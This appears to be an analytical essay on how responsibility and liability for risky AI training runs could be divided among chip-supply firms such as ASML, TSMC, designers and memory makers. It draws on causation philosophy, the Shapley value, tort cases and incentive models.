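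Under the guidance, a supplier that considers a developer high-risk should ask which risks the developer has found and what it has done about them. If the answers are inadequate, the supplier can consult outside sources such as safety ratings and academic studies while it keeps asking. Even after a sale, a company can pressure a customer by restricting support or updates. ASML could similarly refuse to service its machines. Anyone who thinks a company has ignored these standards can complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that offers mediation and must publish a final statement.

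The United Nations expects every company to publish a human-rights policy, approved at its most senior level, that sets out what the company expects of its staff and business partners. For a chip supplier, the most important part is what the policy requires of customers. A policy that covers only working conditions at the company and its suppliers would not help to prevent a dangerous training run. A promise to check how customers use its products would make it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know.

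### Comparing the four inputs

The suppliers' positions in the chain suggest how they compare in knowledge, power and benefit. The comparison is tentative, since a firm may know more or less than its position implies.

| Supplier | Knowledge of the run | Power over the run | Benefit from the run | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Low: knows the chipmaker, not the developer | High, but cannot easily single out one run | Small | High: deals with all leading chipmakers |
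| TSMC | Medium: knows the design and the designer | High: can refuse to make a design | Medium | High: serves many designers |
| Designer | High: often knows the developer | Can choose buyers, but rivals may replace it | Probably the largest | Needs its rivals to cooperate |
| Memory maker | Medium: knows the memory is for accelerators | Can refuse orders, but rivals may replace it | Medium, and higher when memory is scarce | Needs its rivals to cooperate |

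ASML benefits little because its machines account for only a few percent of a data center's cost and can keep printing chips for other customers long afterward.

Ranking the suppliers by knowledge and benefit puts the designer first and ASML last. This nearly reverses the ranking by replaceability, which put ASML and TSMC at the top and the designer and the memory maker at the bottom. TSMC ranks fairly high either way. The two rankings differ most when a designer knowingly sells to a reckless developer that ASML doesn't know exists. Most people would probably blame the designer more than ASML, even if another designer was ready to make the sale.

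Benefit is the weakest of these grounds for blame. Suppose a memory maker sells its stacks at a loss to win a new customer. It has contributed as much to the run as a profitable rival would have, and with the same knowledge. Profit is a better reason to make a firm pay for safety measures than to blame it, because the firm has money it would not have had without the run.

If a firm's responsibility depends on what it knows, it has a reason not to ask who its customers are. Barry and Macdonald describe how clothing companies used to say that abuses in distant factories were beyond their control, and how campaigners replied that the companies should invest in monitoring their supply chains. A chip supplier should likewise be judged by what it could have found out with reasonable effort, and ignorance should not reduce the responsibility of a designer that sells through distributors to avoid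 awkward questions.

### How much each firm owes

Barry and Macdonald distinguish the grounds of a responsibility from its stringency (how hard it is to justify ignoring it) and its demandingness (how much it requires). Young and Miller mainly provide grounds, and neither has a formula for turning those grounds into shares. Trying to construct one shows how much the shares would depend on the weight given to each ground.

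Suppose ASML scores 1 out of 3 for knowledge, 3 for power and 1 for benefit, while a replaceable designer scores 3, 1 and 3. If all three grounds count equally, ASML has 5 points and the designer 7, so the designer bears 58 percent of their combined responsibility. If power counts three times as much as each of the others, ASML has 11 points and the designer 9, and the designer's share falls to 45 percent. Neither theory determines which weights are correct.

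The United Nations avoids this problem by not dividing responsibility. The duty to respect human rights applies "fully and equally to all business enterprises," although what each must do depends on its involvement and leverage. The OECD adds that no company should shift its responsibility to another. This approach is closer to full responsibility than to dividing it into shares, but it still gives the firms different tasks. The designer is best placed to question the developer, TSMC can make its capacity conditional on satisfactory answers, and ASML can demand that chipmakers check their customers.

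So dividing responsibility by knowledge, power and benefit works better for deciding who should do what than for deciding how much each firm owes. That is a serious weakness if the aim is to apportion blame or compensation, but it matters less to a government that wants to make the next run safer.

### Whether power is replaceability again

If power means the ability to stop the run by refusing to sell, it depends on how replaceable the supplier is. A designer whose rivals would certainly take the order has no such power. Giving power a large weight would therefore bring back the ranking that put ASML and TSMC first.

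Even a replaceable designer has some leverage. It can question the developer, offer better terms in return for safety tests, or alert a regulator. It can also try to persuade other designers to set the same conditions, though competition law may limit such cooperation, since an agreement among rivals not to sell to a customer can be illegal. The OECD recommends consulting the competition authorities and being open about joint efforts, but warns that openness doesn't make an anticompetitive agreement lawful. An irreplaceable supplier would not need such an agreement, so replaceability affects how easily a firm can use its leverage.

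Under Principle 19, a firm that contributes to harm should end its contribution even if a rival is eager to replace it. Its leverage determines only what it should do about the harm that remains after that. A designer that knowingly equips a wrongful run should therefore stop selling for that run, even if another designer will take its place. If ASML is only linked to the run, it may continue selling for a time while it uses its leverage to make the run safer.

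## Necessary and redundant contributors compared

ASML could stop a training run by refusing to sell, but a chip designer whose rivals are also selling could not. Philosophers have studied this difference in simpler cases, where two people shoot and kill a third, and the cases differ only in whether it takes one bullet or two to kill him.

### Two pairs of assassins

In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein imagines two assassins who work for different employers and don't know about each other. Both shoot the same victim, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him, so each assassin's contribution is redundant. In her other case, the victim is unusually hardy and it takes both bullets to kill him, so each contribution is necessary, though neither assassin knows this.

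Bernstein considers three views of how responsible the assassins are. They may all be equally responsible, each redundant assassin may be more responsible than each necessary one, or each necessary assassin may be more responsible.

The argument for equal responsibility is that all four assassins did the same thing with the same intention. Bernstein rejects it because it separates responsibility from what actually happened. She thinks that, other things being equal, people are responsible for an outcome in proportion to how much they contributed to causing it. People will probably not accept this principle if they think a reckless driver who hits nobody is as blameworthy as one who kills a pedestrian.

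Anyone who does accept it has to decide which pair contributed more, and the two ideas of causing that Kiener takes from Bernstein give opposite answers. If causing means passing on energy, the redundant assassins each contributed more, because either bullet alone was enough to kill. If causing means making a difference, the necessary assassins did, because the death depended on each of them.

Bernstein supports the second idea with a case of five soldiers who each have a button. A weapon launches only if all five press, and they all know it. They receive an order to fire at a group of innocent children. Four press and the fifth does not, so the weapon does not launch. The fifth soldier seems to be a hero who saved the children. By contrast, if a hundred assassins each have a button that launches a fatal missile, and all press, many people feel that the large number makes each one less responsible.

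The four hardware suppliers are more like the soldiers than the assassins, because ASML and TSMC know that a run needs them both.

Bernstein doesn't choose between the two ideas of causing and sees no principled way to. Neither is a good measure of contribution. If a launch requires two soldiers to press their buttons and one presses hers by dancing on it, she transfers more energy than the other but isn't more of a cause. The but-for test can't measure degrees, since an outcome either depends on an act or doesn't.

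She also points out that the assassins have no control over how hardy their victim is, so any difference in responsibility between the two pairs is a matter of luck, which she calls proportionality luck. The same kind of luck could affect a memory maker that ships enough memory for a whole run. The maker is redundant if a rival's shipment also arrives but necessary if a fire destroys that shipment, even though it has done the same thing in both cases.

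### Doing enough and being able to prevent

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs (2024), in *Graded causation and moral responsibility*, think the puzzle can be partly solved. In their examples, companies dump chemicals into a river, and ten units are enough to wipe out a species of fish. If one company dumps nine units and another dumps one, both contributions are necessary, yet the first company seems more responsible. A company that dumps ten units alone also seems more responsible than one of two companies that dump five each. They conclude that a contribution should be measured by how close it comes to being sufficient for the outcome rather than necessary for it.

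They also argue that adding redundant contributors should not reduce anyone's contribution. If two companies each dump ten units of pollution, a third that does the same doesn't make them any less responsible. When a thousand companies pollute, each may have a partial excuse, but only because polluting has become normal, not because there are so many polluters. This might also explain why each of a hundred assassins seems less responsible than a lone assassin.

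By this measure, the redundant assassins contributed more than the necessary ones. But each necessary assassin alone could have prevented the death, and Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs think these assassins deserve additional blame for failing to do so. The cases are puzzling because these two considerations support opposite answers, and the account doesn't determine which is stronger.

Nobody seems to have applied this account to a hardware supply chain, where the two considerations can agree. Suppose that a run has only one possible lithography supplier, one fabricator and one designer, but that either of two memory makers could supply all its memory. Each of the five firms independently has an even chance of selling. Kaiserman's formula suggests measuring closeness to sufficiency by the probability of the run given that a particular firm sells:

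given the lithography supplier: 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16

given one of the memory makers: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2/16

The 3/4 is the chance that at least one memory maker sells. The lithography supplier comes closer to being sufficient for the run, because the other things the run needs are easier to find. The lithography supplier can also prevent the run. For both reasons, it is more responsible than either memory maker.

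The first ground, however, depends on the assumed probabilities. If the lithography supplier had a 90 percent chance of selling, the probability of the run given that one memory maker sells would rise to 0.225, which is more than 3/16 (0.1875). The ability to prevent the run doesn't depend on these probabilities, so it is the better reason for treating an irreplaceable supplier as more responsible.

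### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The but-for test gives the absurd result that neither assassin in the redundant pair caused the victim's death, because he would still have died if only one of them had acted. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a legal example in which two careless people light separate fires that merge and destroy a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so neither person counts as a cause under the but-for test.

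Lawyers have a better test for such cases, under which an act caused the harm if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some set of facts that actually happened, including the act, was enough to bring about the harm, but would not have been enough without the act. For the fires, one such set contains the first fire, the dry weather and the wind, but not the second fire. This set is enough to destroy the house, but without the first fire it isn't. The same reasoning applies to the second fire, so both people caused the harm.

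The legal scholar Richard Wright named the test. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on a largely identical test by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and on the work of Mackie. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) report that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

The test also works when nobody did enough alone. In another example that Ferey and Dehez discuss, three people separately lean on Paul's car, parked at a mountain lookout, and any two of them are enough to push it over the edge. Two of the three, Able and Baker, form a sufficient set, and Able is necessary to it because Baker could not have moved the car alone. Each of the three is necessary to such a set, so each is a cause, although the car would still have gone over if any one of them had not pushed.

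Wright and Puppe's *Causation* (2016) treats the but-for test as a special case of the NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set), one that works only when an outcome has no more causes than it needs. ASML, TSMC, the designer and the memory maker are all necessary, so the only sufficient set contains all four, and both tests count each of them as a cause. The tests give different results only when several firms supply the same input.

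But the sufficient-set test can't measure how much anyone contributed. Comparing contributors, or dividing a bill among them, also requires a number for the size of each contribution.

### Counting the changes

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer such a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five of the other voters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive. N is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and the degree is 1. Anyone who was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

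In one example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either is enough to break it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change, removing the other rock, would make the throw decisive. If it takes both rocks, each thrower has a degree of 1. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, Billy has a degree of 0. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to prefer a measure that assigns each of them 1/2 even then, since they did the same thing with the same information.

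For a chip supplier, N is the number of other firms that would have had to refuse before its own refusal could stop the run. A designer with a degree of 1/2 would have had to persuade one rival to refuse as well, and a designer with a degree of 1/6 would have had to persuade five.

Whether the number measures moral responsibility is less clear. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might be a better name. They also admit that someone on the winning side of a 100–99 vote may feel less responsible than someone who casts the only vote, although both have a degree of 1.

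Kaiserman builds his objection on this admission. If responsibility seems more diluted in the 100–99 vote than in the 1–0 vote, the reason can't be that each vote was less decisive. He suspects that the reason is the number of other people responsible, and that this also explains why the 11–0 vote seems diluted. Chockler and Halpern would then be relying on the mistaken idea of a fixed total of responsibility. This is a good objection to reading 1/(N + 1) as a degree of blame, but not to using it as a measure of how close a firm came to being able to stop a run.

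Chockler and Halpern define blame separately as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given the available information. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame therefore doesn't depend on who happened to have the live bullets, but this measure also assigns very little blame to someone who knowingly joins a firing squad.

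### The rules side by side

The rules for sharing responsibility give these results for the two pairs of assassins:

| Rule | Necessary pair | Redundant pair |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 1 each | 0 each |
| Sufficient-set test | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Kaiserman | Partly responsible | Fully responsible |
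| Zimmerman | Fully responsible | Fully responsible |

Kaiserman ranks the redundant assassins above the necessary ones, while Chockler and Halpern rank them the other way. Kaiserman considers whether a bullet was enough to kill, not whether the victim would have died anyway. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on how close each assassin came to being decisive, so it doesn't account for whether a shot did all of the killing or half of it. Zimmerman holds all four assassins fully responsible because, in his view, another person's shot is just one more condition. This avoids the absurd result of clearing both redundant assassins, but it means that if a necessary assassin is more responsible, the reason must be something other than the causal role of the shot.

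The Shapley value divides responsibility the same way in both pairs because each assassin joins last as often as first. The assassin who joins last makes the difference in the necessary pair, and the one who joins first makes the difference in the redundant pair.

Ferey and Dehez recommend the Shapley value for dividing compensation when there are more causes than were necessary to produce the harm. They argue that the but-for test is too narrow because it only compares the full group with the group minus one member. If two of the three people leaning on Paul's car are enough to push it over the edge, the third adds nothing to the other two, but would have added a great deal to either one alone. The Shapley value takes these smaller groups into account and assigns each person a third of the compensation.

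The Shapley value can also reflect unequal contributions. In one example, three firms poison a salmon pond, where 75 units of chemicals are lethal. One firm pours in 50 units and the other two pour in 30 each. The fish would have lived without the largest polluter, but they would still have died if only one of the smaller polluters had been absent. Under the but-for test, only the largest polluter is responsible, even though its 50 units would not have killed the fish alone. The Shapley value assigns it two thirds of the responsibility and the others a sixth each.

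In another of their examples, a bridge collapses under 16 units of weight. Three people leave loads of 6, 3 and 3 on it before a train weighing 10 crosses. With the train, the load of 6 is enough to collapse the bridge, and so are the two smaller loads together. If the people are added one at a time, the person with the largest load makes the weight sufficient when added first or second, which happens in four of the six possible orders. The shares are again two thirds, a sixth and a sixth.

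But the largest polluter could have saved the fish by holding back, whereas no one person could have saved the bridge. The Shapley value gives the same shares in both cases, so it can't show who had the power to prevent the harm. Chockler and Halpern's measure does, giving the largest polluter 1 and the person with the largest load only 1/2. However, it also gives 1/2 to each of the two people with small loads, although there are two ways to make the large load decisive, by removing either small one, and only one way to make a small load decisive, by removing the large one. Baier and colleagues note that the measure depends on the smallest number of changes needed, not on how many sets of changes would do. Shapley shares are therefore unreliable for identifying which supplier could have stopped a run, and 1/(N + 1) is unreliable for comparing the sizes of contributions.

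### Three kinds of rival

Ferey and Dehez exclude the necessary pair from their classification because both causes are needed for the outcome. Their work therefore applies less to the four hardware inputs than to competing firms that supply the same input. Whether a memory maker is redundant depends on what its competitors are doing, so having rivals does not by itself make it redundant.

Suppose a run needs 90 units of memory. One maker delivers all 90, while a rival with enough spare capacity to replace it delivers nothing. The rival is not a cause of the run, because it did nothing that could belong to a sufficient set. The maker is a cause, although it fails the but-for test if its rival would certainly have stepped in. The maker's degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on how one models the rival. It is 1 if we may imagine the maker refusing while the rival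 stays idle, and 1/2 if the rival's readiness to step in has to change first.

A firm that sells while a competitor sits idle is more like a lone gunman whose backup never shoots than like the redundant pair of assassins, who both fired. Few people would call that gunman only half responsible, so the redundant pair gives little support to a firm that excuses its sale by pointing to the competitor.

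Suppose three makers deliver 45 units each, giving the run 135 units, and any two makers would have been enough. They are like the people leaning on Paul's car. Each is a cause, none could have stopped the run alone, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If a maker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that exactly one of the other shipments will be lost, and that otherwise both will arrive, its degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2, or 0.6. Such a surplus is probably uncommon within a single run, because developers have little reason to buy expensive memory and leave it unused.

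Finally, suppose the three makers deliver 30 units each and have no spare capacity. If any one of them had refused, the run would have had only 60 units. The makers compete and their products are interchangeable, but they are jointly necessary for a run of this size, just as ASML and TSMC are.

One condition covers all three situations. A maker is necessary for the full run if

its own deliveries > surplus deliveries + what its rivals could add in time

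A maker is necessary if it supplies more units than the surplus and its rivals' spare capacity combined. A maker that supplies 90 units is therefore redundant if an idle rival could supply 90, and one that supplies 45 is redundant if there is a surplus of 45. When the run uses everything the makers can produce, there is no surplus or spare capacity, so each maker's 30 units are necessary. Each maker would still be necessary if its rivals could find another 20 units between them, because the run would be 10 units short without it.

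The next table assumes that the run also has one lithography supplier, one fabricator and one designer, and it leaves the idle rival out of the Shapley calculation:

| | One maker, idle rival | Three makers, any two enough | Three makers, all necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one memory maker have stopped the run? | No | No | Yes |
| Chockler and Halpern, each active memory maker | 1 or 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
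| Shapley share, each active memory maker | 25% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Shapley share, lithography supplier | 25% | 26.7% | 16.7% |

When all three memory makers are necessary, six firms share the responsibility equally, and together the memory makers bear half of it. If a single maker delivered the same 90 units, it would bear a quarter. The problem of counting contributors therefore arises again here, and it affects competitors as much as firms at different stages.

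A maker can be necessary for a run of 90 units without being necessary for every dangerous run. Suppose its refusal would cut the run to 60 units. If the full run adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and the smaller run would add 0.9 in 1,000, refusing removes only a tenth of the risk. If the danger appears only above 80 units, refusing removes all of it. The developer might also use the smaller supply for 50% longer and do roughly the same amount of training, in which case the refusal would mainly cause a delay.

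Even if the makers differ in size and deliver 60, 20 and 10 units, all three are necessary for the full 90. Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs would call the largest more responsible, as they do the company that dumps nine of the ten units. But if the danger appears only at 90 units, the smallest maker could prevent it as effectively as the largest, and each deserves blame for not doing so.

When memory is the scarcest input, as it perhaps was in late 2025, a memory maker can't show that it is redundant just by naming two competitors, because those competitors may already have sold everything they can make.

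## Whether the shares must add up: tort law and incentives

If Zimmerman is right, a memory maker whose stacks are necessary for a run is 100 percent responsible for the risk, and so are ASML, TSMC and the designer. Under equal shares or the Shapley value, the four percentages must add up to 100. Courts face a version of this disagreement whenever several people wrongfully cause one loss, because they must decide how much the victim can collect from each wrongdoer and how much each finally pays.

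### Debts to the victim and payments between wrongdoers

Suppose the four suppliers wrongfully cause a loss of $100 million that nobody can separate into parts. Under joint and several liability, each of them owes the victims the whole $100 million, although the victims cannot collect more than that in total, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains. The victims could sue only TSMC and collect everything from it. TSMC could then claim contributions from the other three, and would recover $75 million if a court divided the loss equally. Under several liability with the same equal division, each supplier would owe the victims only $25 million.

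Joint and several liability is therefore compatible with both views. Each supplier owes the victims as much as if it had caused the loss alone, but among themselves the suppliers have shares that add up to the loss.

The choice between these rules matters most when a wrongdoer cannot pay. If the memory maker is bankrupt, the victims lose $25 million under several liability. Under joint and several liability they still collect everything, because the other three suppliers must cover the missing quarter. *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (Van Velthoven and van Wijck, 2009) describes the case of a man named Barker, who died of an asbestos-related cancer after working with asbestos for two companies and while self-employed. One of the companies had since become insolvent. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each defendant should pay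 only in proportion to the risk it was responsible for. Later that year, Parliament restored joint and several liability for this cancer.

Joint and several liability is only weak legal support for Zimmerman. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan can owe the bank the whole debt without having borrowed any of it. Similarly, if one wrongdoer might go bankrupt, it seems fairer for the other wrongdoers to bear that risk than for the victim to bear it. A person who thinks TSMC is only a quarter responsible can accept that. The later division of the damages among the suppliers is equally weak evidence against Zimmerman, since even people who are each fully responsible must split a $100 million bill.

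### Dividing by causation, then by responsibility

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law. In one of them, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, it recommends apportioning a loss in two steps. A court first divides the loss, as far as possible, into parts with different causes. It then gives everyone who caused a part a percentage of responsibility for that part, and the percentages for each part add up to 100.

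Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, illustrate the method with an English case. Mrs. Webb, a Barclays Bank employee with a leg weakened by polio, stumbled and fell on the bank's forecourt. The hospital that treated her negligently advised an amputation. The court attributed £53,945 of her loss to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. The bank had to bear the whole cost of the fall, because the hospital had no part in it. Both had contributed to the amputation, since Mrs. Webb would not have been in the hospital's care if the bank had maintained its forecourt, and the court put the bank's responsibility for it at 25 percent:

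bank = £53,945 + 0.25 × £112,008 = £81,947

hospital = 0.75 × £112,008 = £84,006

Ferey and Dehez show that this procedure gives the same result as a weighted Shapley value. The ordinary Shapley value would split liability for the amputation equally between the bank and the hospital. The weighted version splits it in proportion to weights, which a court can base on how badly each party behaved.

They also state two limits on what a court may fairly charge. Nobody should pay less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage that would not have happened without them. In Mrs. Webb's case, these limits prevent the court from charging the hospital for the fall. But they rule out no division among four necessary suppliers. ASML alone would have caused no harm, and without ASML there would have been none, so it may pay anything from zero to the whole loss. The same is true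 of the other three. The division therefore depends entirely on the weights, and whether these should be equal or reflect what each supplier knew cannot be settled mathematically.

The causation step affects the shares more when the suppliers contributed to different parts of the risk. Suppose a run using one maker's memory has an expected harm (the probability of harm multiplied by its size) of 60. A second maker's memory, which would be useless without the first maker's, then enlarges the run and raises the expected harm to 100. The original four suppliers were needed for the 60, and all five were needed for the extra 40. With equal weights, each of the original four bears 15 + 8 = 23, and the second memory maker bears only 8.

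This step also excludes harm that would have happened regardless. In a New Hampshire case from 1932 that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a boy lost his balance on a bridge and grabbed an electric wire that a company had negligently left exposed. The shock killed him, but the fall would probably have killed or badly injured him anyway. The court allowed compensation only for the value of his prospects when he touched the wire. The suppliers would likewise divide only the risk that their own run adds.

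### From equal halves to degrees of fault

For more than a century, American maritime law divided the damage equally between two parties who were both at fault for a collision or grounding, however different their faults were. The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned this rule in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co.* (1975).

One night in December 1968, the tanker *Mary A. Whalen* approached a breakwater outside New York Harbor where the Coast Guard's warning light was out. The captain had radar, a chart and a searchlight but used none of them. He turned toward what he thought was open sea and ran the ship aground on a sandbar. The trial court attributed 25 percent of the grounding to the Coast Guard and 75 percent to the ship, but the law required each side to bear half of the damage.

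The Supreme Court held that courts should divide such losses in proportion to fault, and equally only if the parties are equally at fault or nobody can fairly measure the difference. In all other cases, it said, equal division "produces palpably unfair results." The Court acknowledged that comparing faults can be difficult, but noted that the other major maritime nations had apparently done it without serious problems.

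If either a working light or a careful captain would have kept the ship afloat, both faults were necessary for the grounding, yet the Court saw no reason to divide the damage equally. This weakens the argument that indispensable suppliers must have equal shares. A quarter each would be right only if the suppliers were equally at fault or a court could not tell which was more at fault.

### Liability for only part of a loss

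Kaiserman thinks the law goes wrong earlier, when it treats a defendant as either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. He grounds his alternative, partial liability, in corrective justice, the idea that wrongdoers must put right what they have done to their victims. In his view, a firm that only partly caused a loss has only part of it to put right. TSMC would then owe the victims its own share but would not have to cover a bankrupt memory maker's.

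The payments may total less than the loss even when everyone can pay. *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017) gives one set of illustrative figures for Kaiserman's rainstorm example, in which the driver's drunkenness contributed about 82 percent to the crash. The driver would owe that share of the victim's loss, and the victim would bear the rest because no one is liable for the rain's contribution.

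Barker and Steele, in *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, doubt that there is a good ethical or practical reason to replace joint and several liability with proportionate shares. Corrective justice can support either side. If a victim has lost $100 million and would have lost nothing if TSMC had behaved properly, it is natural to say that TSMC has to put right the full loss. Kaiserman has to say that TSMC wronged the victim to a lesser degree because its act caused the loss only in combination with three others. This is the same dispute as over partial causation, so tort law cannot resolve it independently.

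### Four firms deciding whether to sell

Liability can also affect what firms do before any harm occurs. Suppose four firms are all necessary for a project with an expected harm of 100, and each knows it will bear an equal share. The gains below are illustrative and are in the same units of money as the harm.

| Firm | Gain from selling | Share of expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 40 | 25 | Sell |
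| TSMC | 30 | 25 | Sell |
| Memory maker | 15 | 25 | Refuse |
| ASML | 10 | 25 | Refuse |

The four firms together would gain 95, which is less than the harm. Two of them refuse, and either refusal is enough to stop the project.

Equal shares are not essential to this result. Call the expected harm H, firm i's gain gᵢ and its share sᵢ, and let the shares add up to H. If every firm's gain were at least as large as its share, then

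g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ ≥ s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = H

and the total gains would be at least as large as the harm. So if the total gains are smaller than the harm, at least one firm must have a gain smaller than its share. That firm refuses, and the project fails without it. The proof works for any number of firms and any division, however unfair. If ASML bore all 100, it would refuse. If the firms divided the harm in proportion to their gains, the designer would bear 42.1, TSMC 31.6, the memory maker 15.8 and ASML 10.5, and all four would refuse.

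The firms that want to go ahead can't pay the others enough to take part. After bearing their shares, the designer would have a net gain of 15 and TSMC a net gain of 5, so together they could offer at most 20. The memory maker would need 10 and ASML 15 to break even, for a total of 25. Payments among the firms don't change the group's overall loss of 5.

The calculation should also include the developer's gain and share, because a developer that badly wants the run can offer its suppliers higher prices, which raises their gains. If the developer would gain another 50 and bear none of the harm, it could easily pay the missing 5.

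Holding each firm fully responsible would also stop the project, because each would compare its gain with the full harm of 100. The two views therefore lead to the same result in this case. Shares that add up to less than the total gains are riskier. If a fifth of the harm were assigned to nobody, the firms might bear 38, 28, 8 and 6, which total 80. Each firm's share would then be smaller than its gain, and the project would go ahead.

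### Where the proof stops working

The proof assumes that each firm fully weighs its share of the harm. This is doubtful for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. An expected harm of 100 might be a one in a thousand chance of a loss of 100,000. Split equally, each of the four firms would owe 25,000, but a firm with assets of 8,000 can pay only 8,000, so its expected payment is 8. If all four firms are in this position, ASML weighs its gain of 10 against an expected payment of 8, and everyone sells. Joint and several liability would not help much, because the other firms would be bankrupt too, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no courts left to collect. A government could avoid this problem by charging for the risk before the run.

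The firms must also agree on how large the harm is. If the memory maker thinks the expected harm is 50, it puts its share at 12.5 and sells for a gain of 15. If ASML thinks the expected harm is 30, it puts its share at 7.5 and sells for 10. The project then goes ahead even though the designer and TSMC have estimated the harm correctly.

Finally, there must be no rival ready to replace a firm that refuses. A rival that would have to pay 25 enters only if it gains at least 25, so its entry also raises the total gains. But a rival that expects never to pay, perhaps because the courts in its country would not enforce the judgment, will supply the input for any profit, and dividing the harm correctly among the original four firms would then achieve nothing.

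### A safeguard that one firm pays for

Shares that add up are much less effective when a firm has to decide how carefully to supply its input. Suppose TSMC could reduce the expected harm from 100 to 80 by spending 10 on checking where its chips go. The check is worth making because it prevents 20 of harm. But if TSMC bears a quarter of the harm, its share falls only from 25 to 20, which saves it less than the check costs, so it doesn't make the check. If it bore all the harm, it would save 20 and make the check.

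Refusing to sell reduces TSMC's own payment to zero, whereas a safeguard reduces all four payments a little, and the other three firms get three quarters of the saving. Those firms could offer to pay for part of the check. If each gave TSMC 2, the check would cost TSMC only 4, and all four would be better off. But they would need some way to confirm that TSMC had made the check, and each would prefer to let the other two pay.

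The economist Bengt Holmström described the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). As Rasmusen (1987) summarizes his theorem, no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce them to choose the efficient level of effort. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a short argument that can be restated for harm. A firm will spend the right amount on safety only if each additional unit of harm costs it one additional unit of money. With four firms, total payments would then have to rise by four units, but if payments always add up to the harm, they can rise by only one. Border notes that this argument covers only smooth payment rules, then gives a fuller proof.

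One solution is to let the payments exceed the harm and have someone outside the group keep the difference. Van Velthoven and van Wijck discuss an example in which an accident that causes a loss of 750 has a probability of 0.08 if only one firm is active and 0.20 if both are. When the other firm is active, each firm adds 0.12 to the probability, so each should pay 0.12/0.20 of the loss, or 450, if the accident happens. Of the total of 900, the victim receives 750 and the state collects 150 as a fine.

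The four hardware inputs are an extreme case of this, because each supplier adds the whole risk once the other three have supplied theirs. By the same reasoning, each should pay the whole loss. Together they would pay four times the loss, and the state would keep three quarters of the money. Under joint and several liability, by contrast, a supplier that pays the victims everything can recover most of it from the others, so the effect on suppliers' decisions is closer to that of charging each a quarter of the loss.

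Van Velthoven and van Wijck add that firms acting in concert may give up a valuable activity to avoid paying more than the harm it causes, such as 900 for a loss of 750. They therefore recommend joint liability for such groups. Chip suppliers are not a single group, but they plan together years ahead, and having to pay three times the loss would give them a strong reason to decide together.

The order in which firms act also matters. Van Velthoven and van Wijck consider a rule under which each actor takes the situation as it finds it and need not anticipate what others will do later. ASML would then pay nothing, since a lithography machine alone adds no risk, and the last supplier to act would pay for everything. The payments would add up to the harm, but the first firm to act would have no reason to take care. The stricter version they describe is a better rule for ASML, since it also charges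 the first actor for later harm it could reasonably have anticipated.

### Payments that depend on conduct

Holmström's problem arises when payments depend only on the total result. A court that can see what each firm did has more options. Van Velthoven and van Wijck describe a rule that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Revesz proposed in 1989, under which firms that took too little care divide the whole harm equally and careful firms pay nothing. If every firm was careful, they all divide any remaining harm.

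Suppose that each of the four suppliers can buy a safeguard for 10, and that each safeguard reduces the expected harm by 20, from 100 with none to 20 with all four. A supplier deciding whether to buy one would save the following amounts:

| Rule | Saved by buying the safeguard | Buys it for 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm pays a quarter of the harm | 5 | No |
| Each firm pays the whole harm | 20 | Yes |
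| Firms without a safeguard divide the harm | 25 to 35 | Yes |

For example, if the other three have bought theirs, a supplier without one bears the entire remaining harm of 40. If it buys one, the harm falls to 20 and it pays only 5, so it saves 35. Under this rule, the payments add up to the harm and every firm still takes care.

Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, prove a more general result for negligence rules, under which a firm that takes due care pays nothing. By their compensation principle, every equilibrium is efficient if the careless firms' payments always cover at least the harm their carelessness adds. In an equilibrium, no firm could do better by changing only its own conduct. The proof resembles the one about refusing to sell. Any firm could take care and pay nothing, so a firm stays careless only if its payment is no larger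 than its cost of taking care. If the payments together cover the added harm, that harm can't exceed the total cost of preventing it. When refusing to sell is the careful choice, the cost of care is the profit the firm gives up, and the example with gains of 40, 30, 15 and 10 is a special case.

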